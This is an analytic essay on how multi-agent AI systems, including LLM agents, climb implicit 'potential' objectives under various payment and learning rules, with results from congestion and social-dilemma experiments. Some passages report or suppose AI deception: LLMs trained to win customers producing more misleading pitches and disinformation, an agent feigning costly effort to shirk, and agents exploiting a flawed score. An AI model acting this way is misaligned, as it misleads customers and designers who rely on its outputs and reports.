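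Difference rewards don't remove poor local optima either. A third task could be a database migration that is worth 20 but needs both agents. If one agent is on the feature and the other on the bug, neither will start the migration alone, because it would earn nothing, so the score stays at 17. If both work on the migration, losing either one would lower the score by 20, so each earns 20 and the designer owes 40 for work worth 20. This matters if the rewards are payments to the agents' owners, but not if they are only numbers in a training program.

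Wolpert and Tumer applied the idea to routers that send data packets across a network. In their example, six travellers split between two routes each have a cost of 83. When a new link opens between the routes, the first traveller to use it saves 2 but adds 28 to the others' combined costs. Others follow, until all six have a cost of 92. A difference reward would have counted the 28 against the first traveller. In simulations, costs per packet were up to 32% higher when routers always chose the lowest-cost path than when they learned from rewards based on this theory. The learning routers did better despite having less accurate information about costs.

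They also found that a designer could easily choose the wrong G. If routers minimise the total cost of the packets they are sending now, they can raise the average cost over time, because current routes affect later traffic. G has to include these later effects.

A simpler way to make G the potential is to give every agent G as its reward. But agents learn slowly from this reward when the group is large. Suppose the contributions of 100 agents vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The other 99 agents then cause G to vary with a standard deviation of about 10, so an agent that finds a way to add 1 will have trouble noticing the effect. A difference reward subtracts the others' contributions and leaves only the agent's own. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that compares the agent's action with its average action, which is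 even easier to learn from but harder to calculate.

Calculating what would have happened without an agent can take a lot of computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of training methods for LLMs, notes that developers have to either rerun the environment or use a model of it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that this is easier for LLM teams whose whole state is a written record, because developers can replace one agent's turn and rerun the rest. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses difference rewards to stop LLM agents from relying on their partners' work. It replaces most of the reruns with estimates that need less computation, because generating long texts again for every agent would take too much.

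### Groves payments and private costs

Difference rewards require the designer to know the score, but the agents may be the only ones who know some of the costs that belong in it. In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves described payments that address this problem. In the usual version, agents report their costs or values to a planner, who chooses an outcome and pays each agent according to how well everyone else does. Each agent's own result plus its payment then rises and falls with the total, so the agent has no reason to lie.

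*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* adapts these payments to agents that choose actions instead of reporting costs. Let L be a loss that the designer can calculate from everyone's actions, and let Cᵢ be agent i's private cost. The designer pays agent i

tᵢ = −L + hᵢ,

where hᵢ depends only on the other agents' actions. After subtracting its own cost, the agent has

tᵢ − Cᵢ = −(L + Σⱼ Cⱼ) + (hᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cⱼ).

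Agent i can't affect the second bracket. The potential is therefore the negative of the sum of L and everyone's costs, even though the designer never learns those costs.

In the paper's example, two agents choose component sizes x₁ and x₂ that should add up to a target. The loss is (x₁ + x₂ − target)², and the first agent also has a private cost of λx₁². Suppose the target is 10, λ is 1, and both agents start at zero. At each step, the designer announces the rate at which the loss would fall if either agent raised its number. Each agent subtracts its own marginal cost from that rate and changes its number by a tenth of the result. Both first move to 2. The first agent's number then rises to about 3 before falling towards 0, while the second agent's number rises towards 10. The designer thus reaches the lowest combined total of loss and private cost without knowing λ.

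In simulations with 100 identical agents, the total loss was 9.1 times lower than when each agent bore its own cost and an equal share of L. With five electricity producers that had different costs, it was 1.6 times lower. But these agents were simple programs that followed the announced slope, and L was a known, smooth function. The proof that the only equilibrium is the global optimum also requires the total loss to be strictly convex, or bowl-shaped. When the total loss had several valleys, the agents reached a loss 45% below the selfish one but 62% above the minimum.

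The designer still has to know something about the agents' private costs if they all adjust at once. If those costs curve more steeply than expected, the agents can overshoot by more each time and never settle. The analysis also assumes that agents respond to the current signal without trying to influence later ones. A capable agent might stop early and pretend further effort was costly, so that others would do its share.

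The payments need not balance either. Suppose ten agents cannot avoid a loss of 50 and every hᵢ is zero. Each agent owes 50, so the designer collects 500 for a loss of 50, and agents may prefer not to take part. Raising hᵢ can persuade them to join without changing their incentives, but the designer may then have to cover a shortfall. Economists have proved that, in general, no mechanism can combine efficiency, truthful incentives, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

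### Coordinating LLM agents through a shared score

LLM agents write text or code, and designers can rarely calculate a slope for their choices. The method in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) needs only a way to score the result. The system divides the agents' shared document into regions and gives each a "pressure", a number that is higher when the region has more problems. An agent sees one region and proposes a change, which the system tests on a copy. The system then applies the changes that reduce pressure the most.

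If each region's pressure depends only on its own content, every accepted change lowers total pressure, which serves as the potential. This guarantee still holds when regions interact, provided that a change alters the pressure of any other region by at most ε and lowers the pressure of its own region by more than (n − 1)ε, where n is the number of regions. With 20 regions and an ε of 0.1, an agent would have to lower its own region's pressure by more than 1.9.

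Rodriguez tested the pressure system on scheduling meetings, using small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 270 trials per method, the pressure system solved 48.5% of the problems. Agents that discussed the schedule with one another solved 11.1%, and a "hierarchical" system that always worked on the worst region solved 1.5%. On the hardest problems, the pressure system solved 15.6% and the others solved none.

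The results support testing changes against a score more than they support coordination among agents. On easy problems, one agent with the pressure system solved 83.3%, the same as four agents. The hierarchical system was a weak competitor because it tried one change at a time and kept returning to a region it could not improve. It made no changes in two-thirds of its trials. The pressure system used about 16 times as many tokens (units of text) per trial as the hierarchical one, and about four times as many as the agents that talked. Letting a region's record of past success fade over time, so that agents would revisit it, seemed to help on easy problems (96.7% solved, versus 86.7% without fading), but the difference was not statistically significant.

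These agents also had no interests of their own. The system rejected changes that didn't lower the pressure, so the pressure would still have fallen whatever the agents wanted, as long as they sometimes proposed a change that lowered it. Filtering changes this way is a more reliable way to choose a group's objective than rewarding agents for pursuing it, but it works only where the designer can reject any change.

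### Agents that learn to share rewards

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets the agents redesign their own payoffs. Each agent starts out minimising almost only its own loss. It can then assign shares of that loss to other agents, which treat them as their own. The shares always add up to 1, so the group's total loss is unchanged. Each agent tries small changes to its shares for a while and reverses direction if its loss has risen.

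A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how sharing changes the group's objective. Two agents choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, with losses

x² + (y − 1)² and y² + (x − 1)².

Selfish agents both choose 0, and each has a loss of 1. If each assigns a share s of its loss to the other, both choose s. At s = ½, they both minimise the same function, half of their total loss, and each has a loss of ½.

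In a road network with four drivers, selfish learning led to 80-minute trips when 65 minutes was possible, and D3C agents got close to 65. In a game called Coins, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other agent takes its coin. D3C agents came close to the best total, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if an agent cleans a river. When agents were trained on the group's total reward, two of them did all the cleaning. D3C agents took turns, and all ended with a positive reward.

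D3C requires the agents to tell one another their rewards and act on the shares they receive. In the two-agent game, an agent could cut its loss from ½ to ¼ by ignoring its share of the other's loss and choosing 0 while the other still chose ½. D3C is therefore better suited to agents that one developer trains together than to agents from competing companies, unless a contract or a payment system enforces the shares.

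Sharing losses also limits which objectives a designer can reach. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues asked in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* which pairs of numbers could become the equilibrium of the same game. If the shares must add up to 1, both numbers must be at most ½ or both at least ½. If agents can also discard part of their losses, any pair is possible. In a game like matching pennies, no way of sharing the whole loss moves the agents towards equilibrium. If all the agents already have the same loss, sharing does nothing, because any mixture of identical functions is the same function.

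### Why designers end up with potential games

Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing*, asked how much freedom a designer has in choosing a rule that divides the value of each resource among the agents who choose to use it. They proved that if a rule guarantees an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, whatever resources and choices the agents have, it always produces a potential game or a slight generalisation of one.

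If the rule must also distribute exactly the value the agents create, the designer's choice narrows further, to some version of the Shapley value. This gives an agent the average of what it would add over all the orders in which the users could arrive. In the software example, an agent on the feature adds 12 if it arrives first and 2 if it arrives second, so it gets 7, which is the equal share. Distributing exactly the value created therefore brings back the equilibrium worth 14 instead of 17. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues note that in some games even the best equilibrium under such rules achieves only half the possible value. The Shapley value can also take an enormous number of calculations, while a difference reward needs only two evaluations of the score.

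### A score that is wrong

All these methods make agents pursue the function that the designer wrote down, which may not be what the designer wanted. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* explicitly leaves aside whether its loss reflects human values. Rodriguez warns that agents may exploit a badly designed pressure function, and that testing each change separately can miss harm that builds up over several changes. His own regional scores measure empty time slots rather than unscheduled meetings, even though a trial counts as solved only when every meeting is scheduled. Empty slots are a good substitute only as long as agents fill them with the right meetings.

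Better incentives can make such a mistake more harmful. Suppose the bug fix in the software example passes the team's tests and is scored at 5, but opens a security hole that makes its true value −5. Under equal shares, both agents work on the feature and the team gets 14. Under difference rewards, one of them fixes the bug, and the team gets 7 but records 17.

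## Do learning AI agents climb a common function?

Even if a designer gets the payoffs right, the agents still have to respond to them, and the other three views depend on this too. Real agents learn by trial and error or act on habits from training. Some learning methods climb a potential, but others never get near its peak.

### Learning rules that climb

In a potential game, agents that take turns making improving moves always climb the common function. Agents can also learn by fictitious play, in which each agent assumes that the others will choose each option as often as they have so far, and picks its best reply. Monderer and Shapley proved that in a finite potential game, the frequencies of these choices approach equilibrium.

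The agents' choices may not settle into an equilibrium, even when the frequency of each choice does. Suppose two agents each want a server to themselves, both start on server A, and both pick A when they are indifferent. Each expects the other to stay on A, so both move to B. Each has now used both servers equally often, so both return to A, and the cycle repeats. Each agent uses each server half the time, as it would in the equilibrium where both toss a coin, but they collide in every round instead of half of them.

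Log-linear learning, which Blume studied, favours the global maximum. One randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders, and picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where a higher τ means more mistakes. In the long run, the group spends a share of its time at each combination of choices proportional to

exp(potential/τ).

This is because when two combinations differ only in one agent's choice, that agent's gain from switching equals the rise in the potential. At these shares, the group therefore moves between the two combinations equally often in each direction.

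In the earlier investment game, the potential is 6 when neither player invests, 4 when both do and 0 otherwise. The group spends 88% of its time with neither investing when τ is 1, and 98% when τ is 0.5. Players make fewer mistakes at the lower τ, so they also take longer to leave mutual investment. If both start by investing, one pulls out after about 56 turns on average when τ is 1, and after about 3,000 when τ is 0.5. In this game the delay benefits the players, because they earn nothing at the global maximum, where neither invests.

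In many tasks, agents' choices also change the situation they face next. Many AI systems learn such tasks by policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each action in the direction that raises long-run reward. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function of all the agents' policies changes by the same amount as that agent's long-run reward. If every agent follows the gradient of its own reward, together they follow the gradient of this function. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents taking small enough steps get close to a Nash equilibrium. They also showed that a game can lack such a function even if every situation in it, taken alone, is a potential game.

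The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2001) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which all routers received a penalty equal to each packet's travel time. Router A could send packets to C over a slow direct link or by a shorter route through B. At first B sent half of the packets bound for C the wrong way, so A learned to avoid B. Once B had learned the right link, A learned to send them through B.

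### Moving too far at once

These guarantees fail when many agents react to the same information at the same time. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied drivers who choose between two roads, each with a travel time proportional to its traffic. Every day, all drivers make the slower road somewhat less likely. If x is the share of drivers on the first road and b is its equilibrium share, the next day's share is

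x / (x + (1 − x)e^{a(x − b)}),

where a grows with the amount of traffic and with the drivers' learning rate.

Suppose the roads are identical, so b is 0.5, and 60% of drivers start on the first. If a is 4, 50.1% take it the next day. If a is 12, the share goes to 31%, then 81%, then 9%, and soon alternates between about 93% and 7%. Near equilibrium, each day multiplies the share's distance from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). Drivers therefore overshoot by more each time if a is above 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for identical roads.

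The equilibrium here is also the best outcome, but the alternating drivers spend 74% more time travelling than they would at equilibrium. With more traffic, total travel time approaches twice the minimum. If the roads differ, enough traffic makes the share of drivers on each road vary chaotically from day to day. A lower learning rate only raises the amount of traffic needed to cause chaos. The average share on each road over time is still exactly its equilibrium share, so someone who recorded only averages would think that the drivers had settled.

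### Peaks that take too long to reach

Having agents move one at a time prevents overshooting, but it can be slow. Suppose each agent joins one of two teams, every pair of agents has a level of dislike, and each agent's payoff is its total dislike for the agents on the other team. The potential is the total dislike between the teams, because an agent that switches changes this total by the same amount as its own payoff. Computer scientists call finding a split that no single switch can improve "local max-cut".

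If there are 100 agents and each level is a whole number up to 10, the 4,950 pairs have a total dislike of at most 49,500. Each improving switch adds at least 1, so the agents stop within 49,500 switches. But if the levels range from 1 to extremely large numbers, the agents can make exponentially many improving switches before they stop. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is as hard as any in PLS, a class of searches for a local optimum where each step is easy to check. A fast general method for this problem would therefore solve every problem in PLS quickly, and nobody knows of one. Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is equally hard in general, although it is easy on a road network where all drivers share the same start and destination.

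*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) gives the same warning about agents that share a reward. If the agents take turns improving their policies, they reach a local maximum of that reward, but they are known to get there quickly only in games with very special structure. These are worst-case results, and typical groups may climb much faster. Still, they mean that a group can have a well-defined implicit objective and stay far from any local maximum for as long as it operates.

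### Language models and Braess's paradox

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested whether LLM agents reach equilibrium on a network known for Braess's paradox. Eighteen drivers travel from O to D through L or R. On O–L and R–D, each driver loses 10 points multiplied by the number of drivers on that segment. On L–D and O–R, each driver always loses 210 points. At equilibrium, nine drivers take each route, and each driver loses 90 + 210 = 300 points.

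Opening a free bridge from L to R makes every driver worse off. O–L never costs more than 180, so it always costs less than O–R, and R–D always costs less than L–D for the same reason. Every driver therefore takes O–L–R–D, at a cost of 180 + 180 = 360. As the drivers move onto the bridge, Rosenthal's potential falls from 4,680 to 3,420, while their total cost rises from 5,400 to 6,480. Agents that are good at following their incentives should therefore do worse on this network than agents that are bad at it.

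Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played 40 rounds, each instructed to maximise its own payoff. Goodyear and colleagues described the history of play to them in eight ways, which varied in three respects. Agents saw either a full transcript, including their own earlier reasoning, or a summary. They learned either their payoffs or their "regret", which is how much more the best route would have paid. They saw either everyone's choices or only their own. The table gives the average number of agents on the bridge route.

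| Information in the history | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

People who played the same game in 2009 averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms averaged about 13.8. With the same payoffs, the same model's play ranged from a quarter of the way to equilibrium to almost exactly there, depending on how the experimenters described past play. Summaries generally lowered the agents' payoffs, as the paradox predicts.

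The bridge game is a fairly easy test, because one route is best whatever the others do, and agents can see from their regret how much they lost by not taking it. The game without the bridge is harder, since half the agents have to choose differently from the other half. With full transcripts, each route averaged about nine drivers over the whole experiment, but the emptier route typically had only about three at a time, compared with about seven with summaries. In both games, agents also switched routes less when they saw only their own choices. In one transcript, an agent predicted that many drivers would move to the route through R and then moved there itself.

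### Newer models on two roads

Later models have similar trouble with a simpler network. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 if they all take the same road. When agents knew only their own past trips, 99% of them switched roads each morning, which is the overshooting that Chotibut and colleagues described. The average trip took 96 minutes. It fell to 71 minutes when agents saw both roads' travel times from the day before, and to 64 when they saw only a tip naming the emptier road.

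Then the experimenters added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch. About 96% of agents stayed on the crowded road, expecting the others to leave, and trips took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching. The agents stayed put for 100 rounds, and the potential remained close to its worst value. Taking turns would stop overshooting, but it would not help agents that ignore a gain this large.

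Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also less likely to take the emptier road after the warning, but their trips grew by only 3 to 5 minutes. Reasoning before each choice cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning on, got stuck on one road even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

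Trips averaged about 62 minutes in twelve groups of 20 people, with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the reports and others consistently avoided the recommended road, so their choices roughly cancelled out. Mixing messages also helped the AI agents. When 5 of 20 agents saw the warning and the rest saw travel times, trips took 65 minutes, less than when all 20 saw the same message. This suggests that a group of identical agents may be worse at climbing a potential than a varied group of equally capable ones.

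### Who gains while the agents learn

In mixed groups, people took advantage of the AI agents' habits. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 GPT agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

Differences in learning speed can have a similar effect. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated 200 commuters, half starting from each of two places. The commuters used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each route is, usually picks the best and occasionally tries another. On a version of Braess's network, a new link raises the total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400. When everyone learned at the same rate, the total settled between these figures and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, its trips stayed shorter until the end of the simulation, although the total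 was about the same.

On a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, the equilibrium among selfish commuters has the same total travel cost as central planning, with or without a proposed line. When two groups of commuters learned at equal rates on the existing network, total cost eventually fell to the equilibrium level, though each group's travel times kept fluctuating. With the proposed line added, some combinations of unequal learning rates kept total cost permanently above the minimum. Rosenthal's function depends on how many agents use each link, not on which agents they are, so even when a group minimises it, the function does not fully determine who gets the better trips.

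### Agents that plan ahead or follow a default

An agent may also have good reasons not to climb the potential of a single round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two copies of Gemini Pro acted as firms facing a price of 15 minus their total output. Agents told to consider only the current round reached equilibrium. Those planning for ten rounds began at the equilibrium of 5 units each, but by the fifth round both had cut output to 3.75. This raised each firm's profit from 25 to about 28 and lowered the potential from 75 to about 70. Near the end, with little future cooperation left to protect, they went back to maximising their own profit. Agents that learned only the total output played erratically, even though the total is all they need to calculate their profits.

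*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents eventually get close to the equilibrium of a single round if they predict the others' next moves, revise those predictions in light of the evidence, and learn to reply well. GPT agents that stay on a jammed road for 100 rounds don't meet these conditions. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 competed with programs that always made the best reply to the previous round. The quantity it chose to produce came close to equilibrium in all three runs, but the programs' replies were partly responsible for the movement towards equilibrium.

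In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether LLM agents respond to changes in their payoffs. Their game has six players, who start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. Every round, a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. The group's target is 120 units, and if it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with probability p.

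As long as every player keeps something and p is below 1, this game has an ordinal potential. It is the product of the amounts the six players keep, multiplied by the chance that they get to keep them. When one player changes its total contribution, the potential changes by the same factor as that player's expected payoff. If p is below one half, the potential peaks only where nobody contributes. If p is above one half, it also peaks where each player contributes an equal share of the target (20), which is the best outcome for the group.

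Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed about 20 at every positive risk, even 10%. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. When the risk was zero, so that contributing had no benefit, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing and the other four contributed about as much as before.

In the standard prompt, the experimenters wrote that the group "must" reach the target but never gave the player a goal. When they told agents that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still about 20 at a risk of 10%. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might do the same. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at 10% risk to a full share at 90%. When asked separately under the standard prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but this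 made almost no difference to how they played.

The agents did respond to one another. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the pool was safe or the target was out of reach, though Qwen and Grok often kept contributing. But in 1,000 games with programmed partners, only 186 agents played optimally, and for all 186 the optimal contribution was an equal share, which most of them would have contributed anyway.

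Even if agents don't adapt, their owners may replace them with models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of imitation with the payoffs from their games. In a population of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. The player who contributes least always earns more than the others in its group, even if it caused the group to fail. Imitation can therefore spread a choice that lowers the chooser's own payoff, which would be a step down the potential. At moderate and high risk, imitation in a population of 30 that mixed at random instead favoured Gemini, which contributed its equal share.

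### When agents change their connections

So far the function has stayed fixed while the agents changed their actions. In *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, Watson, Mills and Buckley also let agents change how strongly they affect one another. In a simple version, each agent i chooses sᵢ = 1 or −1, and its payoff is the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over the other agents j. Agent i gains from matching agent j if the connection wᵢⱼ is positive, and from differing if it is negative. If connections are symmetric, the potential is half the total payoff, so a move that raises an agent's own payoff also raises the total. But the agents usually can't satisfy every connection at once, and they often stop at a poor local peak.

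If the agents also slowly adjust their connections to raise their current payoffs, each connection rises by a small amount d when the pair matches and falls by d when it differs, a change of d·sᵢsⱼ. This is Hebb's rule, a standard model of how connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. The group therefore stores a memory of its current pattern, though no agent is trying to store one.

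With ten agents, one such adjustment raises the potential of the current pattern by 45d. It raises the potential of a pattern that differs in one agent's choice by 27d, and lowers that of a pattern that differs in five by 5d. If nothing disturbs the agents, this only makes them more likely to stay at the first peak they find. Watson and colleagues therefore assume that occasional shocks send the group to many different peaks. In networks like these, higher peaks tend to attract the group from more starting points, so it visits them more often and reinforces them more. This also raises the potential of patterns that combine features of several good peaks, even if the group has never visited them. The group then gets better at finding choices with a high total payoff under its original connections.

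In *Optimisation in 'Self-modelling' Complex Adaptive Systems*, Watson and colleagues applied the same process to problems such as dividing tasks among agents. *Natural Induction* extends it to simulated social networks and ecosystems that solve Sudoku puzzles. These results support the optimists, but only for groups whose members' interests are already partly aligned. A prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium to find. And if one agent gains from a connection while the other loses, they try to change it in opposite directions, so Hebb's rule no longer describes what they do.

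### A test outside textbook games

LLM agents' training data includes the prisoner's dilemma and congestion games, so a convincing test would use ordinary work and change the payoffs in ways that separate the potential from other explanations. In the earlier example of two agents choosing between a software feature and a bug fix, the experimenter could first split each task's value equally among those who work on it, then also pay each agent 15 whenever its partner fixes the bug. Neither agent can change its own bonus, so the incentives and the potential stay the same, but the bonus changes which choices maximise their total pay. A third version would use difference rewards, which move the peak of the potential.

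| Payment rule | Agents that follow their own incentives | Agents that maximise total pay | Agents with a habit of dividing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | both on the feature | one on each | one on each |
| Equal shares plus bonus | both on the feature | both on the bug | one on each |
| Difference rewards | one on each | one on each | one on each |

The agents would need new partners each time, so they had no future cooperation to protect. They should also choose in turn in some runs and at the same time in others, to distinguish overshooting from indifference to payoffs. Larger groups would be a harder test, especially with tasks where no option is best regardless of what the others do. The experimenter could replay the work from saved states to measure what each agent would have earned from its other options, and fit a potential to half of these measurements. If agents built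 on several companies' models made moves that raised this potential in the other half, and stopped only where no single agent could gain, that would be good evidence that they were climbing it.

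## What happens when the group's objective departs from the intended one

Agents that pursue their payoffs well can still disappoint their designers if the payoffs leave out something the designers care about. Researchers have begun to test this with LLM agents that compete for customers or share resources, and economists have modelled an economy in which such agents do much of the work. Few of them looked for an implicit objective, but several of their games have a potential function that we can calculate from the payoffs.

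### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training LLMs to win customers, votes and attention makes them less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, who each chose a pitch, and the model learned to write more like the one most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. In the other tasks, the models wrote campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

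To measure deception, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag misrepresentations. People checked 20 of its verdicts on sales pitches and agreed with 18. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's best-known result pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. The 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback, after which the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged as deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, only about 3 more pitches out of 1,024. Pitches from this version won 55.9% of contests against those of the untrained model. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 26 both before and after training.

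Other results are stronger. When El and Zou described the customers by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the flagged share of Llama's pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, with an increase in all three rounds. On social media, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests after text feedback, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But Llama's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became more popular. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but sold hardly any more of them, so false claims do not always win customers. The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

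The experiment only suggests an implicit objective, because each model learned by comparing its own drafts and no rival adapted to it. Suppose instead that two sellers adapt to each other, and that each seller's share of customers depends on how much more appealing its pitch is than its rival's. Their implicit objective would then be the sum of the two pitches' appeal. This sum is an ordinal potential, since a seller that changes its pitch wins more customers exactly when the change raises the sum. Total sales stay the same, because one seller's gain is the other's loss. If a false claim adds appeal, both sellers have a reason to make it, and once they both do, they split the customers as before.

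Pessimists can therefore read the result as an early sign of a race in which sellers gain nothing and customers are misinformed. On the market view, an assumption of the first welfare theorem failed because the simulated customers couldn't check what they were buying. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise fabricated information. Refunds, reviews and lawsuits could make a false claim lose more sales than it wins, at least for claims that buyers can eventually check.

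### Social dilemmas with hundreds of agents

When agents share a resource, the number of agents can determine how far their implicit objective departs from their welfare. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three games played by groups of up to 256 agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs, which produced 9,216 programs. Half of the prompts asked for "collective" strategies that put the group first, and half asked for "selfish" ones.

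Each game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents see only how many of them cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a pool, which doubles and is split equally. In the collective risk game, each agent keeps 1 unit or gives it up, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half give. In the third game, agents harvest a shared resource that can run out if they take too much.

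Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows average welfare after about 2,000 generations of copying, where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

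A single round of either of the first two games has an exact potential. In the public goods game with 64 agents, an agent that keeps its unit gains 1 and loses only 2/64, its share of the 2 units its contribution would have become. The potential therefore rises whenever an agent stops contributing, while the group's total falls by 1.

In the collective risk game, the potential, which is the group's implicit objective, equals the number of agents who keep their unit, plus 2 if enough of the others give. The group's total payoff counts that 2 once for every member. The potential peaks when nobody gives and when exactly half do. In a group of 4, the potential is 4 at both peaks, although the total payoff is 4 if nobody gives and 10 if half do. In a group of 64, the potential is 64 if nobody gives and 34 if half do, while the total payoffs are 64 and 160. The potential therefore favours the worse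 outcome more strongly as the group grows.

The simulated users ended up close to that outcome. In groups of 64, Willis and colleagues found welfare of 4% in the public goods game and 23% in the collective risk game. If nobody had cooperated, it would have been 0% and about 24%. This is good evidence that a population can reach the peak of a harmful implicit objective. But the users got there by copying one another rather than working out their own best moves, and the single-round potential leaves out strategies that respond to earlier rounds. Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived better in groups of 4 because some of those groups consisted entirely of collective agents, who earned enough that others copied them.

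Good instructions did not always lead to high welfare. In the shared resource game, groups of 64 agents that all used Gemini's collective strategies reached only about 50% of the possible welfare. But in the public goods game, even Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated enough to keep welfare fairly high.

Pessimists can point out that selfish strategies dominated all three games in large groups. Defenders of markets would answer that nobody in these games owns the resource or charges for using it. In the public goods game, for instance, taxing everyone equally to pay each contributor 1 unit would make contributing slightly better than keeping the unit. This answer is sound, but it requires someone who can observe contributions and collect the tax.

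### More capable models and scarce capacity

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) found that more capable agents overloaded a shared resource more often than less capable ones. In the main comparison, four LLM agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve two of them. An agent scored 1 if it made a request and there was room, or if it held back and there was an overload. Otherwise it scored −1. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5%. Agents that tossed a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

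Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason in similar ways and so make requests at the same time. They also warn that the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, such as the agents' assigned personalities. Most of the models were old by 2026 standards. Calculating the potential of the scoring rule gives another explanation.

| Number of requests | Potential | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
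| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 |

The potential is as high with three requests as with two, even though three overload the resource. If one of the three agents withdraws, there is then room for it, so it scores −1 for holding back, the same as it scored for joining the overload. No agent can gain by changing its choice alone, so the group can stay overloaded indefinitely.

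In another equilibrium, all four agents choose at random, each making a request about 65% of the time. The resource is then overloaded in 57% of rounds, close to the smaller models' result. The coin-tossing agents cause fewer overloads because they ignore their incentives. An agent facing three of them would do best to make a request every time. We therefore can't tell from the overload rates whether the larger models failed to increase the potential or increased it but reached the wrong outcome.

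A designer could fix this by scoring 0 for holding back, whatever the others do. The potential would then be 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for zero to four requests, so its only peak would be at two requests, which is full use without overload. Tossing a coin to decide whether to make a request would also become an equilibrium. So a small change in the payoffs, with no change in the agents' ability, could cut the overload rate of self-interested agents that choose at random from 57% to 31%.

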